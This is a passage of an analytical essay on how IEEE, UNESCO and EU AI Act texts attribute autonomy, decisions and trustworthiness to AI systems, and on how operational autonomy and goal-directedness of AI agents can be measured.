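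Only one of the chapter's nine recommendations plainly gives developers a task, which is to find out how people resolve norm conflicts and how they expect machines to resolve them. Most of the others have a process as their subject or name nobody, as in the recommendation that strategies for limiting harm "must be in place". Removing the agency wording would therefore not be enough to make these recommendations testable, because they would still not say who must follow them.

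On page 186, the committee asks evaluators to describe the behaviour that would reflect the community's norms, verify that the system behaves as specified, and validate that the specification matches the norms. Page 189 lists obstacles for outside evaluators. The training data may be inaccessible, the algorithm may be a trade secret or too complex to explain, and even other software experts may be unable to verify the result. Evaluators with access to how the system reaches its decisions can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that it will always meet stated requirements. Otherwise they can test it in a range of scenarios, including some that a "red team" has devised to make it break its norms. They should report less confidence after such testing, because it covers only a sample of the system's behaviour.

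All of these methods test whether a system conforms to norms. On page 178, the committee suggests "human-machine agreement on moral decisions" as one criterion, but a system could score perfectly on it without understanding any norms. The committee also asks whom systems are accountable to and who has the right to correct them, but does not answer either question.

### The warnings in "Classical Ethics"

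The Classical Ethics committee writes on page 40 that machines do not "comprehend the moral or legal rules they follow", at least in terms of classical autonomy. It adds that machines act according to their programming, and that any morality in the rules comes from the people who designed them. This is hard to reconcile with an "ethical reasoning system" that explains its own reasoning.

On page 41 the committee criticizes the "uncritically applied anthropomorphic approach" of many in industry and policymaking, who describe machines as if they were human. It says that A/IS "cannot, by definition, become autonomous" in the way that living beings are. A few lines later it says that they "can, by definition, qualify as autonomous" if the word means operating independently in certain contexts under rules that somebody has implemented. Both statements can be true because they use "autonomous"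 in different senses, much as Kant and engineers do. But a definition is a weak basis for the denial, because someone who thinks that machines could acquire moral understanding can reject the definition, and the committee offers no evidence that would change their mind.

Its point about readers is stronger. According to page 37, computer scientists mainly use "autonomy" and "artificial intelligence" as metaphors that have become technical terms. The public may not understand them that way, so political debate "may become distorted or misleading." The committee does not want to ban the words, and on page 42 it accepts that people can speak of the "morality of machines" without misunderstanding each other, provided they remember how it differs from human morality.

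Page 46 has an example of the translation this requires. Trust, in the philosophical sense, concerns the claims and actions of people, and machines cannot make claims. The committee concludes that trust in A/IS means "functional reliability", which covers predictability, reliability and security against hackers. A tester can measure at least some of this, for instance by counting failures in a thousand hours of use. The Embedding Values committee uses "trust" to mean something closer to trust in a colleague. It wants people to develop "appropriate levels of trust" in systems that signal their compliance with norms and explain what they did.

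The Embedding Values committee has a rule that would support the sceptics. On page 182 it borrows the idea of "honest design" from Dieter Rams, who held that a product should not look more powerful or valuable than it is. The committee applies this to appearance, such as a robot displaying an emotion that doesn't correspond to anything inside it. If the committee also applied the rule to descriptions, manufacturers would have to be careful with phrases like "ethical reasoning".

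The Classical Ethics committee does not always follow its own advice either. On page 54 it asks what duties various agents, including "A/IS themselves", would have under Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan tradition in which a person is a person through other people. On page 55 it says systems need to be "cognizant of, and sensitive toward" the danger that communities exclude people. On page 64 it recommends programming systems so that they and their users "mutually recognize" the systems' decisions as based on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. It is unclear how a machine that does not comprehend moral rules would recognise this.

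On page 65, the committee uses agency wording to describe properties of a set of rules. It describes a machine that starts from a few simple rules, called axioms, and deduces further rules from them. The committee would like the system to be decidable, so that every rule is either morally allowable or not and nothing remains unknown, and consistent, so that the machine never deduces two rules that contradict each other. "In other words", it writes, "the machine never has moral doubt about an action". But the rules in a tax calculator could also be decidable and consistent, and we would not normally say that the calculator has no doubt about tax. The committee adds that many systems of this kind work only in closed worlds such as computer games, where whatever is not known counts as false, and that they are not viable for real tasks.

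The committee is firmer on responsibility. It writes on page 60 that responsibility for the behaviour of algorithms remains with "the designer, the user, and a set of well-designed ...". The wording is odd because guidelines, like robots, cannot bear responsibility.

### Decisions and legal status in the IEEE text

The General Principles, on pages 17 to 35, apply to every kind of system. Under Principle 5, on transparency, "the basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable". Under Principle 6, on accountability, systems should provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made", although the heading on page 29 omits "all". Neither principle calls the decisions ethical, and both make sense if "decision" means only an output. For example, a lender can make the basis of a refusal discoverable by logging each applicant's data, score and threshold.

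Principle 8, on operator competence, includes the factual claim that systems "can and often do make decisions" that used to require human knowledge, expertise and reason (p. 32). It adds that operators may become less likely to question them. The IEEE wants operators to know when to overrule a system, so these decisions are outputs that a person can still set aside.

The detailed recommendations are mostly about people. On page 28 the IEEE calls for standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", one of which became the IEEE 7001 project. Its examples include a "why-did-you-do-that" button on household robots and, for accident investigators, a data store like an aircraft's flight recorder. On page 29 it says that manufacturers must be accountable and that it should be possible to divide culpability between creators and operators. On page 30 it also recommends a register, so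 that people can always find out who is legally responsible for a system. The system's creators and operators would record details such as its intended use, training data, algorithms and reward functions. An auditor could check whether a firm had filed an entry.

Principle 6 presents explanation as accountability, which blurs the distinction between them. Even if a program explained every refusal perfectly, the applicants would still need somebody to correct the errors and pay compensation.

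On legal status, the executive summary says on page 5 that some systems simulate human attributes such as "partial autonomy", and recommends that they fall under property law. It also recommends that governments and industry identify the decisions that nobody may ever delegate to these systems, and adopt rules on who is legally responsible for the harm the systems cause. Page 20 adds that systems should always be subordinate to human judgement and control, and that "for the foreseeable future" they should not have rights equal to human rights. The statement about rights would leave room for limited legal personality like that of companies, although treating systems as property weighs against that reading.

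### What changed after the 2016 draft

In its summary of the Embedding Values chapter (pp. 5–6), IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public comment, gives the committee's aim as "helping designers" to identify a community's norms, implement them and evaluate the result. The 2019 summary lists the same three tasks in a sentence that no longer mentions designers, and it opens by describing machines as quasi-autonomous agents that must be expected to follow norms.

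The name of the technology also changed, from "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" in the draft to "autonomous and intelligent systems". The new name makes it less clear that AI can be non-autonomous, which the draft's wording allowed for.

The IEEE partly shifted accountability from the systems to their manufacturers. In its 2016 draft, it asked how to assure that the systems "are accountable", and in the 2019 first edition it wrote that manufacturers must be accountable. The 2019 edition still uses the older phrasing in places, referring to ensuring that the "actions of A/IS are accountable" (page 17) and to the long-term goal of "having systems be accountable" (page 189). It also added a chapter on classical ethics, which contains the most explicit warnings against agency wording and had no counterpart among the draft's eight committee sections. The IEEE therefore strengthened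 both the agency wording and the case against it between the two versions.

### UNESCO on decisions and responsibility

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that it would have to change with the technology. Paragraph 2 instead describes systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour" and perform cognitive tasks "leading to outcomes such as prediction and decision-making". This wording leaves unclear whether the system makes the decision or someone using its output does, as when a lender uses a credit score.

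The same paragraph describes systems as working with "varying degrees of autonomy". UNESCO ties this to technical means, such as modelling knowledge and calculating correlations, and does not mention moral judgement. It gives no scale for these degrees, so an assessor could not say how much autonomy a given product has. Elsewhere, without marking the change of meaning, UNESCO uses "autonomy" for something that people are entitled to. Paragraph 32 is about protecting "human autonomy and human agency", and paragraph 24 says that AI should not undermine people's freedom and "autonomous decision-making".

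UNESCO is more careful when it discusses particular decisions. Paragraph 38 describes a decision that "is informed by or is made on the basis of AI algorithms", so the algorithm is the basis for a decision that somebody else makes. A person whose rights are affected should be able to learn the reasons and make their case to a designated staff member at the company or public institution who can review and correct the decision.

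Paragraph 36 goes further in treating AI systems as able to make decisions. People may choose to "cede control in limited contexts", but "as a rule" they should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. This advice makes sense only if people could cede such decisions, and "as a rule" suggests exceptions. Paragraph 26 is stricter, since it requires that humans make the final determination where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. So is paragraph 123, under which humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. UNESCO evidently accepts that a system can produce an outcome that nobody checks, but it denies that responsibility then passes to the system, because an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

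Three further paragraphs support this denial:

- In paragraph 35, states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", at any stage of a system's life cycle.
- In paragraph 42, responsibility and liability for decisions "based in any way on an AI system" should ultimately lie with AI actors, according to their role.
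- In paragraph 68, states should take into account that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves".

Paragraph 68 of the UNESCO text is plainer than anything in the IEEE's executive summary and does not include the qualifier "foreseeable future". It also recommends that states introduce or clarify liability rules where necessary.

These paragraphs assign responsibility to people and organisations, but not necessarily to developers. UNESCO's definition of AI actors includes end-users. If a clinic relied on a faulty diagnosis program, paragraph 42 would rule out blaming the program but would not settle how to divide the blame between the clinic and the developer.

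UNESCO's paragraph 64 calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that people can assess systems objectively and determine how far they comply. This is almost word for word the IEEE's recommendation on page 28, except that UNESCO adds safety and a list of who should write the standards. Paragraph 69, on how new norms can mature into best practices and laws, similarly overlaps with page 29. UNESCO's drafters probably borrowed both passages, though they do not credit the IEEE there. Both versions of the recommendation call for testable requirements without providing one, since neither includes a measure or a limit.

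In paragraph 128, UNESCO also asks states to raise awareness of the anthropomorphization of AI technologies, "including in the language used to mention them", and to assess its ethical implications, especially where children are involved. Under paragraph 127, users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a system that imitates one. Critics of agency wording could cite paragraph 128, and could also ask whether it covers the phrases "cognitive tasks" and "degrees of autonomy".

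### Is "make ethical decisions" a fair summary?

A decision can be ethical in the sense that a lot is at stake morally, or in the sense that whoever makes it weighs moral reasons. A program that allocated hospital beds strictly by age would make ethical decisions only in the first sense, because lives would depend on its output. The Embedding Values committee wants systems to meet the second sense too, since it writes about systems that reason about norms, prioritize them and explain the result. UNESCO's principles and policy areas place demands on states and AI actors, but don't require systems to reason morally.

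| Text | Strongest wording about systems | Is "systems make ethical decisions" a fair summary? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, Embedding Values | "ethical decisions that A/IS will make" | Yes, as a prediction and a design goal, but not as a claim about existing products |
| IEEE, Classical Ethics | "seemingly ethical and moral decisions" | No, except for a few passages that contradict the rest |
| IEEE, General Principles | "can and often do make decisions" | Only without the word "ethical" |
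| IEEE, legal summary | systems that simulate "partial autonomy" | No |
| UNESCO | "cognitive tasks" that lead to "decision-making" | No |

Both texts therefore attribute agency to AI systems, but the kind of agency differs. In the UNESCO text, it is little more than producing outputs with limited supervision. Only the IEEE text's Embedding Values chapter consistently gives machines tasks that sound like a moral agent's, and even there the committee acknowledges that current systems fall far short of a child.

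Quoting the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* without a page number can mislead, because different pages support conflicting descriptions of machines. A hospital buying a care robot could follow page 178 and ask suppliers for a machine that makes ethical decisions. Another hospital could follow page 40 and ask suppliers to confirm that people designed every rule the machine follows and that the machine comprehends none of them.

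## What the EU AI Act says

The AI Act describes AI systems as autonomous and lists decisions among their outputs. A company therefore has to work out what "autonomous" and "decisions" mean before it can tell whether the Act applies to its product.

### Autonomy in the definition

Article 3(1) of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment and, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act this summer, left the definition unchanged.

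In Recital 12, autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. This is operational autonomy, and the recital does not mention moral judgement. Elsewhere the Act applies the word to people. Recital 29, for instance, condemns software that manipulates people in ways that impair their autonomy and free choice. UNESCO also uses the word in both senses, but in the Act the context usually makes clear which one applies.

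The Act has no scale for levels of autonomy. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. It adopted the final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

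The guidelines set a very low threshold for autonomy, which excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that waits for someone to type in data is still autonomous enough if it then produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. A credit-scoring program would easily meet the threshold, even if a clerk entered every application.

Autonomy therefore does little to distinguish AI from other software. An ordinary thermostat is autonomous enough, but recital 12 excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons", as a thermostat does. Whether a system infers matters more. The guidelines apply this test mainly to the building phase, when a system derives a model from data or works from knowledge experts have encoded. Someone checking whether a product is an AI system would look at how its developers built it and would hardly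 need to measure its independence.

The definition also attributes explicit or implicit objectives to AI systems. In the guidelines, explicit objectives are goals that the developer encodes, such as a cost function for the system to minimise, and implicit objectives are goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or training data. The guidelines distinguish both from the intended purpose, which the provider sets. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately, while its purpose is to help one department with its work. An auditor can find a cost function in the code, but implicit objectives are harder to verify because two auditors could infer different goals from the same behaviour.

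### Software outside the definition

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, criticised an earlier version of this approach in *Wired* in 2022. Drafts from the Council would have limited the Act to systems capable of learning, reasoning or modelling. Bryson preferred the Commission's broader 2021 definition, which also covered statistical methods, because she thought the law should address what software does to people. Under a narrow definition, a firm could avoid the rules by using a simpler technique or by claiming its product was not AI.

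The final text is open to the same criticism, since recital 12 still refers to "learning, reasoning or modelling". Suppose one bank scores loan applicants with a neural network and another uses a points table that its staff drew up by hand. An unfair refusal does the same harm at either bank, but only the first has an AI system. Some methods fall between these two, such as logistic regression, which lenders have long used for credit scoring. Recital 58 treats credit scoring as high-risk. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in a passage that excludes certain optimisation software, but they don't make clear whether a credit score based on logistic regression counts as AI.

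Some of their other distinctions are hard to apply. They list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches possible moves and evaluates positions with fixed rules. They also exclude some self-adjusting software because its adjustments do not change its decision-making "in an intelligent way", but give no test for what counts as intelligent.

According to the guidelines, the Act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems, so the fact that a broad definition would cover ordinary spreadsheets is a weaker reason for a narrow one than it seems. Bryson's argument is therefore good, but it does not count against the word "autonomy" in particular. The second bank's points table falls outside the definition because it does not infer anything.

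### Two meanings of "decision"

In Article 3(1), a decision is a kind of output. The guidelines describe decisions as "conclusions or choices made by a system" and say that a decision implies a fully automated process. They add that a recommendation, such as which candidate to hire, becomes a decision if it is automatically applied.

So if the employer stops having a recruiter review the hiring software's rankings and lets the software send rejection letters, the software's recommendations become decisions, even though its code hasn't changed. In this sense, "the system decides" describes how the employer has organised the work, and an inspector can check the claim by finding out whether anyone reviews the rejections before they go out.

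In other provisions, a decision is an act by a person or organisation. *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

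| Provision | Wording | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | "decisions" as a type of output | The system |
| Recital 58 | Emergency triage systems "make decisions" | The system |
| Recital 93 | Deployers "make decisions", but must tell people "the type of decisions it makes" | The deployer, then the system |
| Article 14(4) | "decisions to be taken by natural persons" | The person using the output |
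| Recital 61 | In courts, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity" | The judge |
| Article 86(1) | A decision "taken by the deployer" | The deployer |

The binding articles mostly attribute decisions to people and organisations. The Act most clearly describes systems as deciding in the definition and in the recitals, which do not create duties.

Paraphrases of the Act are less careful than the Act itself. The Commission's summary of Article 86, which is marked as not legally binding, refers to "decisions made by high-risk AI systems". BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had campaigned for the article's right to an explanation, but its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also refers to decisions "made by obscure algorithms". Someone who read only these descriptions could think they should direct their complaint at the software,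 even though under Article 86 they should ask the deployer for an explanation.

### Does any duty depend on the system deciding?

Removing "decisions" from the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) would have very little effect on anyone's duties, because the outputs it lists are just examples. A system that only makes predictions still counts as an AI system.

The high-risk rules do not depend on it either. Under recital 53, a system with a sensitive use listed in Annex III may avoid the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decision-making, "whether human or automated". A program that only detects duplicate applications could qualify. The provider has to show that the program has little influence on the outcome, whether a person or a machine produces it.

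The best candidate for agency language in the Act is Article 26(11), on telling people that they are subject to a high-risk system. In the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the duty falls on deployers of Annex III systems "that make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people. The grammar leaves open whether the systems or the deployers make the decisions. Recital 93 suggests the deployers do, though "assist" fits the systems better. Even if the phrase describes the systems, the duty also covers systems that only assist. If it covered only those, an employer who had removed the recruiter could argue that the program was no longer assisting anyone. The words "make decisions" close this loophole, and the duty still falls on the employer.

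Article 86 has the opposite problem, because it gives a right to an explanation only if the deployer took a decision. The employer might argue that no one at the firm took one, citing the guidelines, which describe decisions as fully automated. A court would probably reject this, since the employer chose to let the program's output take effect. Recital 10 also preserves people's existing data protection rights concerning solely automated decisions. But the employer's argument would be harder to make if the Act used "decision" in only one sense.

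Autonomy, unlike decisions, affects a duty under the Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of a high-risk system. In a conformity assessment, an assessor must therefore judge whether the oversight suits the system's autonomy. Under the guidelines, providers should consider autonomy when planning oversight. Neither the guidelines nor the Act has a scale for autonomy, so two assessors who agree on every fact about a system could still disagree about how much oversight it needs.

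The rest of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and decide, "in any particular situation, not to use" it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Recital 79 makes the provider responsible for placing a high-risk system on the market, whether or not the provider designed it. These duties begin to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

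However, attributing a decision to a person does not guarantee that the person makes it. Someone who approves 200 recommendations an hour may be confirming the system's decisions rather than making their own. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. The claim that a human makes the decision can therefore be as hard to verify as the claim that the system does.

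The Act is more specific about biometric systems that identify people at a distance, for example by facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can make exceptions for police and border control. Recital 73 suggests that the system's logs could record these confirmations. An inspector could then check that two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully they examined it.

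### Technical words in public law

Words like "decision" are also hard to interpret legally when public authorities use AI. *User accounts* (Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson, 2024) argues that EU technology regulation turns technical concepts into legal ones before they have an established legal meaning. Such concepts can act as "transplants, even irritants" in the law, because courts cannot rely on the concepts' original fields to interpret them.

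Koivisto and colleagues' main example is "deployer", along with "user", the term it replaced in the drafts. Research on human-computer interaction describes users in detail, but not in the way the law defines them. Public law is built around the relationship between the state and the citizen, in which the state has more power and owes the citizen certain protections. If a benefits office uses a program to assess claims, the AI Act calls the office a deployer, the same word it uses for a shop that buys software to screen job applicants. Koivisto and colleagues worry that this obscures the office's public power, and that the new concepts mostly leave citizens out.

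The definitions partly support this. Article 3, in the European Commission's text, defines deployers, importers and distributors, but not the people whom a system affects. But Article 86 does give affected people a right, and the Act leaves other law on public authorities in place, so the benefits office still has whatever duties it had before it bought the program.

"Decision" is a slightly different case because it already has a settled meaning in public law, where a claimant can usually appeal against a decision. The main risk is therefore that readers will apply this meaning to a program's output.

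### Electronic persons

The EU once considered going much further than calling AI outputs decisions. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

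The proposal was mainly about who would pay, and Parliament was not claiming that robots have moral understanding. But Parliament did connect autonomy with responsibility, reasoning in the resolution that the more autonomous robots are, the less one can regard them as simple tools in the hands of manufacturers, owners or users. Operational autonomy is treated here as a reason to look beyond the people involved, but that conclusion does not follow. If anything, a manufacturer that sells a machine able to run unattended has more reason to check in advance what it might do.

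In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against making robots "electronic persons". They argued that the idea overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and was inappropriate on legal and ethical grounds. Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had argued in 2017 that people could use an electronic person to shield themselves from liability, and that a robot without money of its own could not compensate anyone.

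A defender could reply that companies are legal persons too, and that a law could require each robot to have insurance or a fund. That would answer the point about money, but the robot's legal personality would then add little for the victim, who could claim directly from the insurer or fund.

Parliament changed its position within four years. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, it stated that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The AI Act follows the later view, and recital 6 says that AI should "serve as a tool for people".

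### "Trustworthy AI"

While Parliament was abandoning the term "electronic persons", the Commission's expert group was making "trustworthy AI" central to EU policy. Its 2019 ethics guidelines called for trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The Act has adopted the term. Recital 1 includes promoting trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes, and recital 27 lists the group's seven principles, including human oversight, transparency and accountability.

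Several critics say that AI cannot be trustworthy because it is the wrong kind of thing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy, and called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry. He had worked on the group's list of non-negotiable bans on certain uses of AI, and objected that the final guidelines had softened it.

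Bryson argued in 2018 that no one should trust AI. In Bryson's view, trust is a relationship between peers in which one relies on the other's promises without being able to check everything. Promises about software come from the organisations that build it, not from the software itself, and the public should be able to inspect those organisations' work and hold them to account.

The ethicist Mark Ryan developed the argument in 2020 by comparing three accounts of trust. The first defines trust as relying on someone to act with goodwill. The second defines it as expecting someone to do what they ought to, which makes sense only if they can be responsible for failing. AI can satisfy neither account. The third requires only a rational prediction that the other party will perform well. AI can satisfy that, but Ryan considers it mere reliance, not trust. Someone who relies on a bridge may not feel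 betrayed by it if it collapses, though they might well feel betrayed by the engineers.

The expert group anticipated part of this objection. It acknowledged in its glossary that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and said the term also covered the people and processes in a system's life cycle. "Trustworthy AI" would then be shorthand for a reliable product from accountable providers. Recital 27 supports this reading because it explains its principles in terms of how people develop and use AI systems. Robustness, for example, means developing and using them so that they withstand problems and attempts at misuse.

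The reply works for careful readers of the Act, and a conformity assessment doesn't depend on the word "trustworthy". According to recital 64, systems become trustworthy by meeting the mandatory requirements, and an assessor checks those. The shorthand is riskier outside the Act. A customer who hears that a medical chatbot is trustworthy may believe its advice for that reason, though the provider has shown only that it keeps proper records and has tested the software. Ryan's distinction would help here, since a customer who hears that the chatbot is "reliable" may at least ask how often it is wrong.

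### Definitions in other texts

The EU's definition closely resembles the one revised in 2023 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Recital 12 says that the Act should follow such international work. The wording on inference and outputs is almost the same, but the OECD puts autonomy in a separate sentence, which says that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. The Commission's guidelines treat autonomy as a necessary condition, but almost any software meets it, so the difference has little practical effect.

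The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", which the revision replaced with "explicit or implicit objectives". The new phrase describes machine learning better, because a system can learn to pursue a goal that no one wrote down. It also removes the reminder that people set the goals.

A 2024 OECD explanatory memorandum ranks AI outputs by autonomy, from predictions, which leave the most for people to do, to decisions, which leave the least. For example, a driver-assistance system might predict that a shape on the road is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to brake. The Commission cites this memorandum, but its own guidelines say that predictions require the least human involvement. That is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' statement that decisions involve no human intervention.

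Some American laws describe systems as making decisions. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, classified a system as high-risk if it "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. But the law placed its duties on developers and deployers, who had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

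California's employment regulations have contained similar wording since October 2025. They define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about employment matters such as hiring or promotion. As in Article 26(11), the definition covers both cases, so an employer whose software discriminates can't escape the rules by disputing whether the software or a recruiter made the decision.

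## Which kinds of agency can be verified

The critics' third premise, that no available procedure verifies the agency that texts attribute to AI systems, is plainly wrong for some senses of agency. Anyone can see whether a system is the subject of a sentence, a lawyer can look up whether software is a legal person, and accident investigators routinely establish causes, as they did after the Therac-25 overdoses. The remaining senses are operational autonomy, the pursuit of goals and moral agency.

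### Operational autonomy

An evaluator can check how independently a system runs by listing its permissions, counting how often people step in, timing how long it works alone, or reading its code. These methods can give different results for the same product.

Permissions are the simplest to check. An engineer can list the files, accounts and machines that a system can reach, and the actions that need approval. The list shows what the system could do unattended but not how often it does so.

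*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes two measures for agents that must obey a security policy. The first is the total number of human interventions on the tasks an agent completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks alone, and another 20 after one approval each, scores 60% when *k* is zero and 80% when *k* is one. The benchmark assumes that the human would approve every request, so it measures how often the agent has to ask but not whether a tired reviewer would read the requests.

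The most detailed figures on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It timed each "turn" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

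Neither measure is easy to interpret. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so it looks less autonomous by turn length. Interventions may fall because the software makes fewer mistakes or because users have stopped checking. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which an auditor who counted only approvals would mistake for a loss of oversight.

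Task length is a measure of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Anthropic wrote, METR's figure for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Almost all turns in Claude Code are far shorter, but METR's figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs, and nobody interrupts the model during METR's tests. A system's autonomy can therefore mean what it can do alone or what its users let it do alone. Article 14 of the AI Act, which ties human oversight to a system's "level of autonomy", does not specify which.

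A conformity assessment takes place before a product goes on sale, when the assessor has no users to study but can still read the code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes without running it. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

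| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of agents | Fixed in advance | Unbounded | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
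| Actions | Conversation only | Running any code | 0.30 |

Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement. The raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which the framework's code does not reveal. Inspecting code also misses behaviour that appears only when the system runs. Some questions would remain even with perfect access. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and say it might depend on which actions need approval.

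So the third premise is false for operational autonomy, as long as the text names a measure and the conditions of use. For example, a laboratory can check whether a system "completes 80% of these tasks with at most one intervention each". It can't check whether a system "operates with a high level of autonomy", because that phrase names no measure and a system can score high on permissions but low on task length.

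### Goal-directedness

Texts that call systems "agents" often imply that the systems pursue goals. This claim is harder to test because people can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. For example, someone could say that a rock rolling downhill wants to reach the bottom.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, however well it does so, because the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

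Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses left. An experimenter who sees the mouse go right cannot tell whether it is after the cheese or always goes right. The experimenter therefore moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, its choice depended on where the choice would lead.

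The test requires experiments that intervene on the system, because watching it in normal use is not enough. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, their algorithm can use the results of these experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat and its design process together are one. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for successful behaviour. Once training ends, the program no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do, although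 the training process would have. Much of the product's apparent agency therefore comes from its developer.

This conclusion fits a language-model agent less well. If a coding agent reads a notice that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it may choose another command without retraining. An evaluator could test this by changing the command, telling the agent, and recording which command it chooses.

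*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The evaluator picks a possible goal and models how systems would behave if they pursued it with varying competence but were otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actual behaviour than a uniform guess does.

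In a simpler version of the mouse example, the mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model assigns its moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so an assessor could not compare raw scores from a short task and a long one.

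Poor performance might reflect either weak pursuit of a goal or weak ability. A chess beginner may be trying as hard as a grandmaster. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

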